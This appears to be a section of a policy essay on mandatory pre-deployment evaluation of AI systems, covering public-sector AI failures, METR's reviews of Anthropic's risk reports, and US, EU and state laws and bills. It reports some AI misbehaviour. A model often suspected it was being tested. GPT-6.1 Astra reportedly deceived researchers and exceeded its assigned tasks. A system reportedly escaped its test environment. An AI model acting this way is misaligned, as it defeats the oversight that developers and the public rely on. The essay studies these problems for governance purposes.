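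Some evidence suggests that requiring authorization can delay an AI system's wider use. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other checks their reading aloud for signs of learning problems. Internal rules required an impact assessment and authorization before the tools could be used more widely. For the reading tool, reviewers demanded a comparison with existing screening, limits on who could see the risk scores, and a way to refer children to qualified staff. Both tools worked well enough technically but were still in limited use when the paper appeared. Some of the delay came from ordinary problems, such as getting access to schools and data, so the assessment accounts for only part of it.

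## Requiring evaluation before more capable systems are deployed

The school system that held back its reading tool knew what the tool was for, so its reviewers knew what to ask. Governments now also use general-purpose models, which are built without a fixed set of uses. Some checks that would have caught earlier failures work just as well for these models, but others work poorly.

### When someone could have found each failure

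Some failures could be found by reading the law carefully. Hesse's police law, for example, put no limit on the methods of analysis. Past data would have revealed other failures, such as Robodebt's false debts. Amsterdam needed a pilot to learn that its corrected fraud model was now biased in the opposite direction. Only real use could show that someone in Buenos Aires would add thousands of people to a system for finding fugitives even though they were not wanted.

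Reading the rules and checking old records take little effort, and together they would have revealed the causes of much of the documented harm, including the all-or-nothing reading of the Dutch childcare rules and the wrong identity number that led to Guillermo Ibarrola's jailing. The pilot mattered most in Amsterdam, where officials had already done these easier checks.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

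If a benefits agency wants a general-purpose model to read claimants' files and pick out suspicious ones, nearly all the earlier checks still apply, from estimating how common fraud is to running a pilot.

A model is harder to evaluate before anyone has chosen a use for it. The fraud calculation at the start needed a trait to look for, a base rate and two error rates. A model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions has no single set of these.

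Evaluators therefore test for a few severe dangers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the three covered in the August 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. The US government has concentrated on hacking. A June 2026 executive order told three agencies to build classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

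A government that buys such a model needs both these tests and checks on tasks such as reading payslips, because a model could pass all the tests and still misread a payslip, and checking payslips would not show whether it can break into a computer.

The evidence can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Even an unchanged model can do more harm if an agency connects it to new tools, such as a payment system. An approval therefore has to specify the model version and tools it covers.

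### Evidence that only the developer has

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, including failed tests and records of model misbehaviour inside the company, and outsiders see what developers agree to show them.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about risk. One, made in February 2026, was that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR saw unpublished material as well as the report, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the public version to change in the ways it had anticipated in its updated review.

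METR published the other review in October 2026 as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This gives much less reassurance about more capable models than about those of July 2026.

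METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Companies can make outside assessments more credible by giving assessors enough access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies did not make METR omit anything important to its conclusions. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case had no comparable assurance from an outsider. But participation in the pilot was voluntary, so another developer could refuse.

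### Models that suspect a test

A general-purpose model may behave differently if it recognises a test, unlike PATTERN, the US prison risk tool, which gives a prisoner the same score whether or not it is under review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

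The figure weakens the evidence from good behaviour, though it does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. If every run is informative, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such situations. If they trust only the 40 runs in which it did not suspect a test, that limit rises to about 7%.

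More realistic tests would help, as would monitoring in real use, where a model that wrongly suspects it is being tested also has a reason to behave well. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a report based on 25 expert interviews, describes audits before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring models during use and investigating incidents afterwards.

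### A release that testing stopped

Despite these problems, testing can stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, it had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Such behaviour matters most when a model works without human help, which this one was supposed to do much better than its predecessor.

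OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so the delay is good evidence that its tests were more than a formality. The delay was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. A developer with a lower standard could have released a similar model. The decision was also about public release, but companies often use new models internally first. On the date covered by Anthropic's August report, the company was using its most capable model only internally.

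Testing can be dangerous. In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, quoted Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin on an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment and reached other systems. A duty to evaluate models before public release would come too late to prevent such incidents. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations asked for more scrutiny of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", with mandatory, independent audits.

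### Voluntary promises in the United States

No US federal statute requires developers to have a model evaluated before they release it. A June 2026 executive order invites them to submit their most advanced models for a government security review. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that the final order cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30 after the White House worried about competitiveness. The order expressly avoids creating a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

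In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start a month before those standards are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing.

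### Laws already passed

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, says developers should evaluate such a model particularly before first putting it on the market. Developers do not need approval to release the model, but the European Commission can later fine them or ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

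California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required risk assessments and safeguards before release and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a new model.

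*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later rules. This is a sensible purpose for a first law, although the French camera trial shows that legislators may proceed without the evidence they asked for.

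New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires published frameworks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Both states count a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring as an incident, while a federal draft is narrower on this point, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

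Illinois's SB 315 goes further on independence. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But the audits aren't tied to releases, so at the pace OpenAI kept in autumn 2026, a company could release and replace several models between two audits.

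### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. In an earlier House draft, these were government-certified auditors that large developers would have to hire, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions.

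The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models become more capable. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says developers should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

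The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version required developers with large revenues and AI budgets to have an independent audit every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

| Law or bill | Must evaluation come first? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer must evaluate; a non-binding recital says before release | Commission, after release; no approval needed |
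| California SB 53 | Developer must publish its risk assessments by release | No approval needed |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer follows its own published framework | No approval needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual outside audit from 2028, not tied to release | No approval needed |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Yes | Federal regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, by government evaluators, including before internal use | Commerce Secretary |
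| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent evaluation, but no approval before each release | Federal government, if a model is dangerous |

A power to refuse approval differs from a power to block mainly when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in Amsterdam and in the French camera trial. An approval rule makes a developer wait until it can show that its model is safe enough, while a blocking power lets the developer go ahead unless the government shows that the model is dangerous.

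Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The government would have to prove this risk in court, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that these requirements might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

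A court hearing would protect developers from officials who want to punish or favour a company. But imminence is an awkward test, because an evaluation can show that a model could help someone make a weapon but not that anyone is about to use it that way.

These laws and bills would do little about the kinds of harm in the earlier government cases. The July text of the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A repeat of Robodebt would almost certainly fall outside this definition. It therefore remains necessary to require public bodies to assess their own uses of AI.

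### Ordering tests that do not exist yet

A law can also require evaluation before anyone knows how to do it properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that one proposed federal framework depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The institute's main worry is that if Congress overrides state laws years before the federal tests are ready, neither may protect the public in the meantime.

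One Senate bill would have given the Energy Department 90 days to start standardised tests for dangers including loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That deadline was optimistic, given that the First Step Act allowed 210 days to develop a prison tool, a much simpler task, and the tool was full of mistakes.

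Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. Their concern is reasonable, but a rushed test could give false reassurance. The draft partly addresses the delay by giving the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to halt models almost immediately. Congress could also make simple duties start early, such as giving evaluators access to models and keeping records of incidents, while researchers work on the harder tests.

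### "Any lawful use"

Governments also buy from these developers, and a contract can set how an agency may use a model without a legislative vote. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US Defense Department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department held that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military does.

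The department is right that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature, because its executives answer to shareholders and a rival may accept the terms they refuse. But knowing that a use is legal doesn't help an agency predict how often the model will fail, so Robodebt's averaging would have needed testing even if parliament had approved it. Laws also tend to lag behind technology, as when British police used old common law powers for live facial recognition.

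A separate risk analysis matters more when a contract allows any lawful use, because the supplier no longer rules out the uses it considers most dangerous. The White House memo on high-impact AI would not meet this need for the military, since it does not cover national security systems.

### Objections to mandatory evaluation

One objection is that nobody can foresee what a new model will do. This is partly true of general-purpose models, so staged release is better than relying on a list of predicted harms. The developer first gives the model to a small group of vetted users, then widens access as evidence comes in, as an agency does with a pilot. This works only if someone decides in advance what result would stop the next stage. It also doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. For those models, the main evaluation has to come before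 the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model).

Delay also does harm. A 90-day review of GPT-6 Astra that began at its launch in September 2026 would have ended in December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. People would have spent the autumn without a useful tool, and the review would have covered an outdated model. Even 30 days is a long time for a security team that needs a better model to find flaws before attackers do.

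Evaluators could reduce the delay by working alongside developers during training, as government staff embedded under the SAFE AI Act might, and by checking minor updates more briefly. A waiting period also usually does less harm when a public agency wants to use AI on people who cannot opt out, because the agency can keep using its existing process. That process may have its own errors, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers for bias, so the agency should measure the errors of both the existing process and the AI system.

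Many people expect mandatory tests to become a formality, with good reason. US agencies filled environmental statements with vague forecasts, and ICE used its face-matching app for months without finishing the required tests. The White House accord could also become a formality, since companies can meet its first audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

Independent evaluators are the usual remedy, and METR's reviews show that outsiders with access can publicly disagree with a developer. But an auditor who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and charging the developer for them. Government evaluators have a different conflict of interest, because their colleagues may want to buy the model. Publishing the results would help in both cases, as would letting approvals expire unless new results justify renewing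 them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Resilience has a clear advantage over evaluating models before release. Stronger computer security, for example, protects a hospital even from an attacker using a foreign model that no regulator has tested.

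This argument is about priorities, so governments can accept it and still test systems. Defenders can also use the test results to decide what to prepare for. Resilience is harder when the government itself causes the harm. A hospital can improve its security, but a welfare claimant cannot do much about a wrong decision except appeal. Even successful appeals against Robodebt debts did little for other claimants.
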